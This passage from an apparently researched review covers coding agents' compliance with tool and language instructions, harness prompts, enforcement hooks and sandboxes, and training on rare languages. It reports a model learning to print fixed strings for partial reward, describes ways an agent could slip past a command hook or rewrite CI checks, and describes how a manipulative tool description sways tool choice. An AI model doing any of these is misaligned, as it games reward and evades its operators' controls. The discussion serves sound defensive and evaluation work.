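| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% |
| StepFun-3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% |

The difference between the two columns averaged 5.8 percentage points over the 12 models. This understates the contrast, because the rules against the default are also part of the first column, where they make up about 52 percent of the verdicts. Removing them gives a clearer comparison:

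compliance with the other rules ≈ (77.8 − 0.52 × 72.0) / 0.48 ≈ 84 percent

Models therefore followed about 72 percent of the rules that opposed the default and about 84 percent of the other rules.

Not all of the 12-point gap comes from learned preferences overriding instructions. A model passes a rule that matches its default even if it never reads the rule, so a model that sometimes overlooks instructions would also show a gap. The two groups of rules may also differ in difficulty. To measure override strength, researchers would need each rule's pass rate with and without the instruction. Huang and colleagues used the runs without the instruction only to label the rules.

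Their measurements are also noisy. A language model gave 87 percent of the verdicts, at least in part. When a second model rejudged a sample, the two agreed on 62 percent of the cases where both reached a clear verdict. But the gap also appeared in the verdicts that came from automatic checks alone, where it was 13 points rather than 5.8.

Rules about tool use had a pass rate of 82 percent, higher than rules about workflow (76 percent) or the form of the output (71 percent). One example of a tool-use rule in the paper is to pass structured rather than free-form parameters, which is a much smaller demand than writing a program in OCaml. Still, these figures don't suggest that agents are especially likely to disobey rules about tools.

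### Where the instruction appears

*Harness-IF* places rules in five parts of an agent's input: the system prompt, the description of a tool, the description of a skill (a reusable set of instructions for one kind of job), the project's context file and the user's message. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave nine older models two contradictory style rules, each in a different place. They swapped the rules between the two places so that neither place always had the more natural rule.

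| Place | Compliance in the main test | Average rank in a conflict (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 83.1% | 3.78 |
| Context file | 79.1% | 2.22 |
| Skill description | 78.6% | 4.56 |
| System prompt | 73.6% | 2.22 |
| User's message | 54.5% | 2.22 |

The middle column can't show which place works best, because the rules differed from place to place. Every rule in the user's message went against the default, which probably explains much of the low score there.

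The conflict experiment is a fairer comparison. From its 889 decisive runs, Huang and colleagues estimated a strength for each place with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. The probability that a rule in place A prevails over one in place B is:

P(A prevails) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the two strengths. The context file had a strength of 0.65, the user's message 0.60, the tool description −0.53 and the skill description −1.29. A rule in the context file should prevail over a skill description about 87 percent of the time, over a tool description about 76 percent, and over the user's own message about 51 percent.

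The context file and the user's message nearly tied, so a user's request for a rare tool may not override a conflicting rule in the file. If the file says to write scripts in Python and the user asks for one in OCaml, the agent may treat the two instructions as equals. A user who wants an exception is better off saying explicitly that the request replaces the rule in the file. However, the experiment used only four pairs of style rules, and only six of the nine models individually reproduced the overall ranking.

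### "Use this" and "do not use that"

An instruction to use OCaml and a ban on Python can have the same purpose, but an agent may not follow them equally well. In *Harness-IF*, models failed 23.8 percent of the rules that required an action or set a minimum, and 20.8 percent of those that forbade an action or set a maximum. The rates are close, but the two groups of rules differed in content, so the comparison provides little evidence about how to word any particular rule.

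In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four wordings of the same rule in the context files of 86 Python tasks. The rule required the comment `# @tracked` below the first line of every function the agent added or changed. It was written as a command, a command with a reason, a condition ("If you add or modify...") and a prohibition ("Never add or modify... without"). A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

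| Agent | Command | With a reason | Condition | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen Code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The plain command worked better than the prohibition for all four agents, though the difference was not statistically significant for Opus 5 or Qwen3-Coder-Next. The prohibition is an awkward double negative that still requires the agent to write something, so it differs from "do not use Python". The test also used only one wording for each style. The safest conclusion is that a direct command works better than a roundabout one.

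Adding a reason to the instruction had no consistent effect on compliance. The reason given, that an audit system used the comment to find functions an agent had touched, made no difference to Opus 5, lowered compliance in Sonnet 5 and raised it in gpt-oss-120b. A reason that affects the task itself, such as the server not having Python, might work better.

An agent would be unlikely to write `# @tracked` without the rule, so the comment's prior must be close to zero. Opus 5 nevertheless complied in 78 percent of sessions under a strict standard. If a session involved five functions and the agent complied on each independently, 95 percent compliance per function would give about 77 percent per session. A near-zero prior evidently doesn't stop a capable agent from complying when it only has to copy a few characters from the instruction. The two agents in Qwen Code mostly ignored the same rule,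 and Tsuchida and colleagues can't tell whether the models or the harness were responsible.

#### Forbidding a familiar tool

Real context files contain bans on default commands. The one for Microsoft's code editor VS Code prohibits agents from using `npm run compile` to compile TypeScript files. *ContextCov* (2026), which cites this example, distinguishes between an agent failing to consider such a rule and giving priority to a common pattern or to finishing the task quickly. The paper proposes turning written rules into automatic checks that alert the agent when it has broken one.

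*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) reports the closest test of such bans. The models wrote programs from a prompt rather than working in a repository. Tang decided in advance which requirements went against a model's usual approach. In the main experiment, models met 90.5 percent of those requirements and 99.8 percent of the ordinary ones. Stating the requirements in short tags instead of full sentences made no detectable difference.

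Most of the failures came from two web programming tasks that required models to put styles in a separate file called a CSS module. In more than 80 percent of attempts, the models wrote the styles directly into the page instead. One of the tasks also required a single output file, so models couldn't fully meet both requirements.

A follow-up with Claude Opus tested eight other bans, nine times each. The model never broke seven of them, including bans on Python's standard logging library, on `pathlib` (a library for file paths) and on f-strings, the usual way to insert values into text. The eighth ban was on `urllib`, a library for web requests, which the model was told to replace with a lower-level network connection. It made its requests over that connection but broke the ban all nine times by importing `urllib.parse` to split web addresses into their parts.

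That failure resembles an agent that writes the requested OCaml program but runs Python for a side calculation. The model followed the ban in the work it most obviously covered, but broke it in a minor step where the familiar tool was convenient. Tang acknowledges that the model may also have read the ban as applying only to web requests. A more precise rule would name the parts an agent might think are exempt, for example "do not import anything from urllib, including urllib.parse".

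### Early and late in a session

An agent may follow an instruction at first but stop following it as its own output fills more of the prompt. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested the length of the context file, the rule's position in it, the number of files and whether another rule contradicted it. None of these affected compliance nearly as much as the amount of code the agent had already written. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6 percent.

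If the odds of complying fall by 5.6 percent with each function, an agent that starts with a 90 percent chance of complying (odds of 9) would have a 74 percent chance after 20 more functions (odds of 9 × 0.944^20, or about 2.8). The actual decline wasn't steady, so this calculation shows only the size of the trend and can't be used to predict a particular session. The researchers also noticed the pattern during the analysis and hadn't planned to test for it.

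*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found a similar drift in tool choices on long tasks, although it didn't test instructions. It measures how closely an agent keeps to a standard path of tool calls. The differences it compares were statistically indistinguishable from zero until halfway through a run, then grew. According to the paper, each departure from the path makes the next more likely. An agent might drift from Dune to Python in the same way. If so, a reminder late in the session could help more than a longer rule at the start.

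### Choosing among equivalent tools

Some experiments measure preferences among tools that do the same job, without an instruction to use any of them. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, gave models five interchangeable services for each of ten jobs, such as weather forecasts or translation. They rotated the order of the list and measured how far each model's choices were from an even split:

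bias = ½ × sum over all K services of |share of choices − 1/K|

With five services, the bias is 0 if a model uses each one 20 percent of the time and 0.8 if it always uses the same one. The seven main models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37. They also tended to favour services near the top of the list, especially when they had no clear preference. The best predictor of a choice was how closely a service's description matched the user's request, but the measured features explained less than 40 percent of the variation.

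Small changes to a tool's description can have a large effect on how often a model uses it. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two copies of the same tool and edited the description of one. When an added sentence said that the tool was the most effective and that the model should call it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used that copy more than seven times as often as the other. Combining several edits raised the ratio to more than 11. With no edits, GPT-4.1 used the first tool listed in 80 percent of cases and the second in 14 percent.

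Two copies of the same tool have no important differences, so there is little to offset the effect of such a sentence on a model's choice. The result is still useful for harness developers. If a harness offers both a general shell and a dedicated command for building with Dune, their order and descriptions could shift an agent's choice before any project rule takes effect.

### No test isolates rarity

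None of these trials varies how rare the requested tool is while keeping the instruction and the difficulty the same, so they can't show whether compliance falls as a tool becomes rarer. *Harness-IF* sorts rules by whether they go against a default, but not by how strongly. Tsuchida and colleagues tested a very improbable comment but didn't compare it with a common one.

Blankenstein and colleagues ran the only experiment here that changes a model's exposure to a tool. They continued pretraining Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens filled with the description of one language-detection service. The model's use of that service rose from 0.6 percent to 12.8 percent, which multiplied the odds by about 24. Most of the increase came in the first third of training. This is direct evidence that exposure can create a preference, but the model was free to choose any service, so the experiment doesn't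 measure how exposure affects obedience to instructions.

Package managers would suit the missing test because many Python projects work with any of several. For the same tasks, researchers could write "install packages with pip", "with uv" or "with PDM" in the context file, and then ban the package manager the agents prefer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses a similar design for single words, with 2,500 prompts, each with an obvious one-word answer and an instruction not to use that word.

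Outside such experiments, researchers can check whether agents' commits follow the rules in a project's files, as *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria et al., 2026) does. But they have less control over which tools the rules name, and it is harder to tell what the agents would have done without the rules.

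## Evidence from real repositories

Context files in real repositories often specify which tools agents should use. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 public repositories and classified a sample of 332 by hand. In the sample, 75.9 percent of the files had instructions for running the tests, and 63.0 percent had instructions for building or running the project. The paper's examples include the commands `npm run build`, `uv venv` and `yarn test:core`.

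These categories group common tools with rare ones, so they don't show how many instructions go against an agent's default, but some clearly do. For example, the AGENTS.md file for systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux machines, requires agents to run every build with `mkosi -f box -- meson compile -C build`. An agent would be unlikely to choose that command on its own, and the file forbids agents to invent their own build commands.

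### Turning rules into measurement scripts

Voria et al. checked whether agents follow context files in everyday work. They matched 621 versions of these files with 6,541 commits (recorded sets of changes) that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made in 268 repositories. They paired each commit with the version in force at the time, so they didn't judge an agent by a rule that a developer added later.

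A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. The researchers kept an instruction if the file stated it directly, it described something concrete that an agent could do, and the changed files would show whether the agent had done it. "Run the linter" fails the last condition, because a commit doesn't record which commands the agent ran.

For each remaining instruction, a second model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten test cases. Each test case was a pair of invented commits, one that followed the instruction and one that broke it. If the instruction was to use camelCase for method names, one commit might add `countErrors` and the other `count_errors`. The researchers accepted a script if it got at least two test cases right and another script got at least 60 percent of the same cases right. They then ran the accepted scripts on every commit that changed a relevant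 type of file, which gave 18,594 verdicts.

| Instructions left after each step | All kinds | Build and run |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and concrete | 8,726 | 767 |
| Checkable from the changed files | 6,552 | 189 |
| With an accepted script | 4,123 | 130 |
| With at least one relevant commit | 2,053 | 62 |

### Always or never

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8 percent of the relevant commits, but few instructions were near that average. Where an instruction was relevant, agents always followed 54.4 percent of instructions, never followed 37.3 percent, and followed the other 8.3 percent only sometimes.

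Part of this split comes from small samples. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and 26 percent had only one, so their rate could only be 0 or 100 percent. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86 percent were still at one extreme or the other. If agents had a 60 percent chance of following each instruction in each commit, only about 9 percent of instructions with five commits would have been followed in all five or in none (0.6^5 + 0.4^5).

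Faulty scripts could also produce extreme rates, because a script that checks an instruction incorrectly tends to make the same mistake on every commit. When Voria et al. inspected 94 accepted scripts, only 67 (71.3 percent) checked the instruction correctly. The most common fault was treating an example in the file, such as a particular filename, as a requirement. Such faults can't explain the whole split, because even if every faulty script gave a rate of 0 or 100 percent, about 81 percent of the correctly measured instructions with five or more commits would still have extreme rates.

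A harder problem is that the scripts check whole files, not just the lines an agent changed. A small edit to a file that already used camelCase throughout would pass almost regardless of what the agent wrote. If old code in the file broke the rule, the commit would fail even if the agent's changes followed it. Some of the split may therefore reflect the projects' existing code rather than the agents' behavior.

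The study also doesn't show what the agents would have done without each instruction. The same data link commits to successive versions of each file, so researchers could partly solve this problem by comparing an agent's commits shortly before and after a developer added a rule.

Copilot followed its instructions in 66.0 percent of relevant commits on average, Claude Code in 52.2 percent and Codex in 51.2 percent. The gap between Copilot and Claude Code is small in statistical terms but remains among instructions with more commits. Voria et al. did not adjust for the kinds of rules in each agent's files, so Copilot may have had rules that were easier to follow.

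### Commands that leave no trace

Build and run instructions had the highest average rate, 69.9 percent, among categories with at least 50 measured instructions. Testing instructions averaged 49.2 percent, and instructions about the development process, such as how to format commit messages, averaged 34.0 percent.

The 69.9 percent figure is weak evidence of whether agents ran the right commands, because it covers only 62 of the 767 direct and concrete build and run instructions, the ones a script could check from files. For example, systemd's rules ban shortening test output with `head` or `tail`, and a commit can't show whether an agent broke that rule.

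Some wrong commands leave evidence in commits. A project that uses pnpm records exact package versions in `pnpm-lock.yaml`, while `npm install` creates `package-lock.json`. Counting the agent commits that add `package-lock.json` to a pnpm project would give a minimum rate for this mistake. The count would miss uses of `npm test`, which changes neither file, and sessions in which the agent deleted the extra file before committing. Researchers need the agents' trajectories to measure those cases.

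### What the harness tells the model about tools

An agent's choice of tools also depends on text from its harness that users rarely see. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents, each in an empty directory with the same short prompt, and intercepted the first request to the main model. Besides written instructions, the request contains tool definitions, which give each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The researchers also measured how much of the written instructions concerned when and how to use tools:

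| Harness | Tool definitions, share of latest request | Tool guidance, median share of written instructions | Tool guidance, latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 77.4% | 26.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Code | 72.3% | 19.8% | 19.6% |
| OpenCode | 63.2% | 17.8% | 8.1% |
| Codex | 40.5% | 23.7% | 19.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 18.9% | 17.9% | 27.7% |

Claude Code's latest request was 74,078 characters long. A context file of 638 words, the median length in Voria et al.'s data, would add roughly 4,000 characters, or about 5 percent of the total, and "use pnpm" would be one line of that file. Length doesn't measure influence, though, and the study didn't test how this text affects behaviour.

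The harness, rather than a learned preference, could plausibly explain some of the apparent preferences, even in agents that have more tools than the single bash tool in Mini-SWE-agent. If the shell tool's description used `npm test` as an example, that alone could make the agent more likely to use npm. In an experiment by Faghih and colleagues, adding one sentence to a tool's description increased the tool's use more than sevenfold. A large harness has many such descriptions, since Barbaste and colleagues count 43 separate tools in Claude Code.

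The harness can also change from one day to the next. Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for finding others, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next release restored the definitions a day later. Researchers who record only the model would miss such a change. To separate the harness's effect from the model's, they could keep the model and the task fixed and remove every mention of a particular tool from the harness's text.

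Even that test might not isolate what the model learned in pretraining. Willison (2026) quotes a statement that OpenAI's Codex models "are trained in the presence of the harness". A habit learned in one harness during post-training could persist when the model runs in another.

Harness instructions also affect which commits researchers can find. In 492 of the 493 Claude Code releases that Paixão and colleagues captured, the shell tool's description included an instruction to add a co-author line to commit messages. Voria et al. took their commits from AIDev, a dataset that uses this line to identify Claude Code's work. Claude Code commits without the line may be missing, so the data could over-represent sessions in which Claude Code followed its instructions.

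### Libraries in existing projects

Agents working in real projects use a much wider range of libraries than models do on isolated tasks. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests from the AIDev dataset, written by five agents in TypeScript or JavaScript, Python, Go and C#. Together, the agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, while each model in the earlier benchmark by Twist and colleagues used 32 to 39.

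The models' favourite libraries were also less dominant. NumPy appeared in 125 of the 2,720 Python pull requests that imported any library, or less than 5 percent. FastAPI appeared in 114, while Flask, the models' usual choice when they wrote a web server from scratch, was not among the ten most imported external libraries.

These differences don't show that agents choose more freely than models in a chat, because the pull requests come from 1,832 repositories with far more varied needs than a benchmark, and in most cases the project had probably already chosen the library. The study counts an import whenever an agent adds the line, even if the project already uses the library elsewhere. Only 1.3 percent of the pull requests added a package that the project had not already listed as a dependency. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models nearly always keep the cloud provider already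 in a user's code.

New dependencies are a better guide to the agents' own choices. In Python, the most common were requests, openai-agents, openai, NumPy and pandas, so familiar libraries return to the top of the list. But even requests, a library for web requests, appeared in only 24 of the 200 Python pull requests that added a dependency. Much of the variety came from a few pull requests that set up new projects, and users may have specified some of the libraries themselves.

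Agents imported external libraries in 38 percent of the TypeScript pull requests but added a dependency in only 9 out of 7,480, a figure that looks too low to trust. Twist and Zhang extracted dependencies by matching text patterns in partial files, which they acknowledge can miss cases. They also suggest that agents avoid new packages because agents often struggle to install them.

Surrounding code therefore seems to outweigh an agent's default choice among popular libraries, mainly because agents reuse what they find. None of the four languages in this study is rare, so the results don't show whether the same is true in an OCaml project.

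### Reports from users

Developers have described agents that run the wrong package manager. *Solving the Issue of Claude Code Running npm install in pnpm Projects* reports that Claude Code tends to run `npm install` or `npx` even in projects that use another package manager. The article's first remedy is a rule in CLAUDE.md to use pnpm, which reportedly works in most cases but not all. An account like this shows that the failure happens, but not how often.

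When Claude Code runs npm, it is probably not because it rates npm as the better tool. Asked for a package manager in JavaScript and TypeScript projects, it recommended pnpm in 76 of 135 answers and npm in 31, according to Amplifying's *pnpm* page. This gap between what Claude Code recommends and what it runs resembles the one Twist and colleagues found between the languages models recommended and the ones they wrote.

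Python shows a similar contrast. Amplifying, a research firm, found that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 recommended uv in all 45 answers, and Codex with GPT-5.3 did so in 37 of 43. Yet in the AGENTS.md trial, agents almost never ran uv unless the context file mentioned it. These results don't contradict each other, because the trial used older models on existing repositories, where an agent has less reason to introduce a new package manager. But they show that a model's recommendation is a poor estimate of how likely it is to run a command by default.

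Other complaints are weak evidence of a learned preference. In *Codex not processing root level Agent.md*, a user describes a file whose instructions included installing packages with pnpm and talking like a pirate. The log showed that Codex read the file, but the user says it followed none of the instructions. A preference for npm can't explain why Codex ignored the pirate instruction. The likelier cause is the filename. The file was called `Agent.md` instead of `AGENTS.md`, so Codex may have treated it as ordinary project text.

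In *Forcing agents to use venv*, a user of the code editor Cursor complains that its agents ignore the project's virtual environment, a separate Python installation with the packages the project needs. When a command fails as a result, the agents abandon the test and carry on. The user also asks where to put an instruction about this, so the agents may never have received one and may just have followed their default.

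Anthropic's troubleshooting guide similarly explains that when Claude ignores an instruction, the instruction file usually did not load, loaded from an unexpected place or was overridden by another file. In Claude Code, `/context` lists what has loaded. Reports of ignored tool instructions should include that list, the exact rule, the harness version and the command the agent ran.

File length is another possible cause. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per CLAUDE.md file because longer files reduce adherence. The median file in Voria et al.'s data had 110 lines, so most projects are probably within that limit.

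### Enforcement outside the model

A team that needs pnpm used every time can make the harness or the operating system reject npm. Naming pnpm in the project's `package.json` isn't enough, because anyone can still run `npm install` there. A developer, zanminkian, raised this problem with the maintainers of Corepack, a tool that manages package managers for Node.js.

#### Hooks

A hook can check each command before it runs. AI Hero's *How to use Claude Code hooks to enforce the right CLI* gives a short script that receives each proposed command from Claude Code. If the command starts with `npm` followed by a space, the script blocks it and returns a message to use pnpm instead. Claude then tries again with pnpm.

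The tutorial's hook matches only at the start of a line, so `cd web && npm install` would pass. `npx` would pass too. The tutorial therefore overstates the protection when it says that the hook makes the wrong command impossible to run. A safer hook would split the line into separate commands and check each one, but an agent could still write and run a script that calls npm.

The hook in the article on pnpm projects rewrites the command instead of blocking it. This saves a turn and suits tools with nearly identical commands, such as npm and pnpm. A hook could not rewrite `python count.py` into an OCaml program, so a team that wants to enforce a language has to block the command and leave the agent to write the OCaml.

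#### Permissions and sandboxes

Some harnesses have a built-in setting for blocking tools. GitHub's reference for Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, lists a `--deny-tool` option that blocks named tools without asking the user.

OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a sandbox that the operating system enforces and a policy on when the agent must ask for approval. The sandbox typically limits the agent to the current workspace, and network access is off by default. With the network off, neither npm nor pnpm can download a new package, so the sandbox limits the damage from a wrong command without making the agent more likely to choose the right one.

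Barbaste and colleagues compared April and July 2026 releases of the same harnesses and found that developers were moving rules for agents' behaviour from prompt text into configuration. Codex had also copied the names of Claude Code's hooks exactly, which should make it easier for a team to use the same checks in both.

#### Removing the default tool

The surest way to keep an agent from falling back on Python is to run it on a machine without Python, though the agent could still install it if it has network access and permission. Other tools may also depend on Python. For example, if an OCaml project's build script calls Python, the agent can't build the project.

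#### Checks on the finished work

Many teams use continuous integration, a server that builds and tests every proposed change. Voria et al. suggest it as one place to enforce workflow rules that agents follow unreliably. For a pnpm project, the server could reject any change that adds `package-lock.json`. For an OCaml project, it could build and test the code on a machine that has Dune but no Python. The agent should not be able to edit these checks, since it could rewrite them to pass.

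Continuous integration checks only what the agent submits, so it can't detect a Python prototype that the agent deleted. A hook can detect the prototype but doesn't show whether the final OCaml code works, so a team that cares about both needs both kinds of check.

Neither makes an agent better at OCaml. If the agent lacks the skill and Python is blocked, it will write a broken OCaml program or run out of time, when it could have written a working program in Python. This matters little for package managers. For a rare language, a team should block Python only after checking that the agent can complete similar tasks in that language.

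## Training models to use rare languages and to follow the instruction

Hooks and permissions can stop an agent from using Python, but they don't make it better at writing OCaml. Training can improve a model's skill in a rare language or make the model more likely to use that language when a user asks for it. Success at one doesn't guarantee the other, since a model could learn to write excellent OCaml and still start every small script in Python, even when asked for OCaml.

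### Translating Python into training data

More OCaml code would be the obvious remedy, but public collections already contain most of what exists. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, found that training longer on the existing code could even lower a model's scores. Examples that a model invented directly in a rare language were too poor to help. Their method, MultiPL-T, starts from Python code that already works:

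1. A model writes tests for documented Python functions, and the researchers keep the functions whose tests pass and cover the code well.
2. The model translates each function into the rare language several times.
3. A small compiler translates the tests, and the researchers keep only the translations that pass.

The first step left 133,168 Python functions. The whole process produced tens of thousands of tested examples in Julia, Lua, OCaml, R and Racket. The researchers used these to fine-tune models, which means training existing models further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A model with 15 billion parameters generated the examples, but they also improved larger, better models with 34 billion and 70 billion parameters.

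*Bridge-Coder* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had the model solve each task in a common language first, with comments explaining the steps, and then use that solution as a guide for the rare one. Training began with the guide in the prompt and later removed it, so the finished model could write the rare language directly. On the HumanEval exercises, this raised DeepSeek-Coder's average in R, D, Bash and Racket from 23.6 to 42.3 percent.

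### Rewarding any program that works

Both methods depend on correct code in the rare language, but Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, needed only problems, tests and a way to run programs. They used reinforcement learning and judged each program solely by what it printed for a given input, so the same tests worked in every language. For example, a Python test that `is_not_prime(2)` returns `False` becomes a problem in which the program must read 2 and print "False". The main training set is 5,369 programming-contest problems that already had this form.

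For each language, the researchers wrote a short configuration file. Apart from the lines that install the language, Julia's contains only this:

```yaml
prompt: Use Julia 1.11.
filename: snippet.jl
execute: julia snippet.jl
```

OCaml and Fortran needed more help because the model almost never succeeded in them. The researchers collected its faulty programs, asked OpenAI's o3 for advice on avoiding their mistakes, and put the advice in the training prompt. The OCaml advice includes a reminder that `+` adds integers and `+.` adds decimals. Each of these two languages took about an hour to set up.

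#### A reward calculation

The model writes 32 programs for each problem. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Training then compares each program with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the problem is to write an OCaml program that counts error lines, and 2 of the 32 programs pass. The average reward is 2/32 = 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375), or about 0.242.

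- A program that passes has an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about 3.87.
- A program that fails has an advantage of (0 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about −0.26.

Training raises the probability of the tokens in the two successful programs and lowers the probability of those in the other 30 by much less. A cap on each update keeps a few lucky programs from changing the model too much. If 16 programs had passed, the advantages would be 1 and −1, so a success counts for more when it is rare. If none pass, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

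Groups without a success are a serious problem for rare languages. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) warns that a base model writing in such a language makes so many syntax errors that it rarely receives a reward. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved the Fortran problems in 0.09 percent of attempts. If those successes were spread evenly, only about 2.8 percent of 32-attempt groups would contain one (1 − 0.9991^32). These were still enough for the model to learn. It received no reward for the first several steps, then began to improve, and 6.64 percent of its programs over the whole run were correct.

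The reward also depends on using the requested language. A Python program submitted for an OCaml task earns 0 because the checker tries to run it as OCaml. Agnostics therefore gives models some training in following the language instruction as well as in programming, but it measures only programming skill.

In a separate experiment with Lua, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues gave a partial reward of 0.2 to programs that ran but printed the wrong answer. The model learned to submit "drafts" that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". It solved 19 to 20 percent of the benchmark problems, compared with 23 percent under the all-or-nothing reward.

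#### Scores before and after

The researchers tested the models on 499 other contest problems, without the extra advice in the prompt. These are the percentages solved on the first try:

| Language | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11 | 23 | 11 | 25 |
| Julia | 10 | 22 | 9 | 25 |
| R | 10 | 15 | 9 | 19 |
| OCaml | 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
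| Fortran | 0 | 15 | 0 | 17 |

Each score after training comes from a separate model trained only on that language. The share of the 4B model's OCaml programs with syntax errors fell from 55 to 35 percent, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60 to 32 percent.

The 7 percent score in OCaml is still low, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 6 percent on the same test. These are all first-try scores, and an agent that can compile and revise its code would score higher.

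Some of the improvement may come from learning how the tests work. For example, R has several ways to read input, and only one works no matter how the program is run. The 4B model also improved on the MultiPL-E benchmark, where it only has to fill in a function. It gained 7 points in R and 3 in Lua and Julia, but the gains in Lua and Julia were much smaller than on the contest problems.

The paper also reports that Agnostics beats distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers. Qwen3-4B scored only 3 percent in Fortran after fine-tuning on 1,987 solutions by Sonnet 4. This comparison is weak because the paper describes no step for removing wrong solutions. Sonnet 4 solved only 12 percent of the Fortran benchmark, so most of its training examples could have been wrong.

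#### What happened to the other languages

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues write that the training doesn't lower performance in other languages. Their scores support this for Python, but not for the other rare languages in the Qwen models:

| Qwen3-4B, extra training in | Python | Lua | Julia | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Lua | 33.0 | 23.0 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Julia | 35.1 | 8.4 | 22.0 | 3.9 |
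| R | 31.6 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 15.0 |

The model's scores all fell for rare languages it had not practised, and so did the 8B model's. The equivalent scores all rose in DeepSeek Coder and SmolLM3, which received the same training, so the training doesn't always cause this loss.

One possible cause is that a model trained only on requests for Lua starts to write Lua when the user asks for R. Its Python scores stayed steady, so it can't be doing this for every request, but it might confuse one rare language with another. Counting the languages in the failed programs would show whether it does. If so, training on a mixture of languages should fix the problem.

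### Completing code in Pharo

Kier, Zaitsev and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, had the narrower goal of suggesting the next piece of code while a developer types. They worked with Pharo, a dialect of Smalltalk with about 2,000 public repositories, compared with 26 million for Python. Its syntax is also unusual. Pharo has no `if` statement, so a programmer writes `(level = 'ERROR') ifTrue: [ count := count + 1 ]`, which sends the message `ifTrue:` to the result of the comparison.

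The researchers found 748 repositories with a suitable licence, kept the 415 that loaded in a recent version of Pharo and used its current file format, and extracted 387,159 methods. They had to write their own tools to read the code, and report that this kind of preparation took far more effort than the training. They then trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in two steps:

1. **Further pretraining.** For a quarter of the methods, the model predicted the whole text. For the rest, it filled a gap of 3 to 10 tokens that covered a complete unit of syntax.
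2. **Fine-tuning.** The gap began at a random point and ran to the end of the statement, as it does when a developer pauses in the middle of a line. The researchers mixed in some exercises from the first step so that the model wouldn't forget them.

They tested the models on Pharo versions of two sets of programming exercises, HumanEval+ and Exercism. The table gives the percentage of gaps that the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, filled correctly:

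| Model | HumanEval+, complete units | HumanEval+, random positions | Exercism, complete units | Exercism, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.1 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 36.1 |
| After step 1 | 89.1 | 27.7 | 84.8 | 21.5 |
| After step 2 | 89.0 | 52.8 | 85.8 | 43.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, for comparison | 95.1 | 51.5 | 91.8 | 41.1 |

The first step made the model better at filling gaps that were complete units but much worse at filling gaps at random positions, which are closer to real use. It probably learned to expect gaps that matched whole units. Training on a rare language can evidently improve one task and harm another, so these completion scores are weak evidence of how well the model would create a Pharo project from scratch as an agent.

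The trained model was slightly better than Claude at random positions, but Claude was still ahead on 2,185 gaps taken from real commits. For these gaps, Kier and colleagues measured how closely each suggestion resembled the developer's own code. When the prompt included other methods from the same commit, Claude scored 83 out of 100 and the trained model scored 76. Claude may have seen some of those repositories in training. Unlike Claude, the small models can run on a developer's own computer, where the 3B version took 0.5 to 0.7 seconds per suggestion.

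### Languages with almost no public code

Companies often have internal languages that no public model was trained on. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) studies this situation using two new public languages, Gleam and MoonBit. In July 2025, GitHub had 2,900 Gleam repositories and 400 MoonBit repositories.

No tests existed for these languages, so the researchers translated 154 problems from HumanEval and 355 from MBPP. They also assembled McEval-Hard, a set of 227 harder problems in nine languages. Building the benchmarks took about 340 hours of work. On McEval-Hard, four models from 2024 and 2025 solved 59 to 89 percent of the problems in Python and Java, 27 to 84 percent in five low-resource languages, and about 1 percent or less in Gleam and MoonBit. Most failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors.

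#### Which method won

Giagnorio and colleagues first tried to help the models through the prompt. Five similar pieces of code worked better than extracts from the documentation in 15 of 24 comparisons. A manual written to cover exactly what the benchmarks required did better still on the easier problems. Training on the small amount of public code was more effective, as these percentages for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B show:

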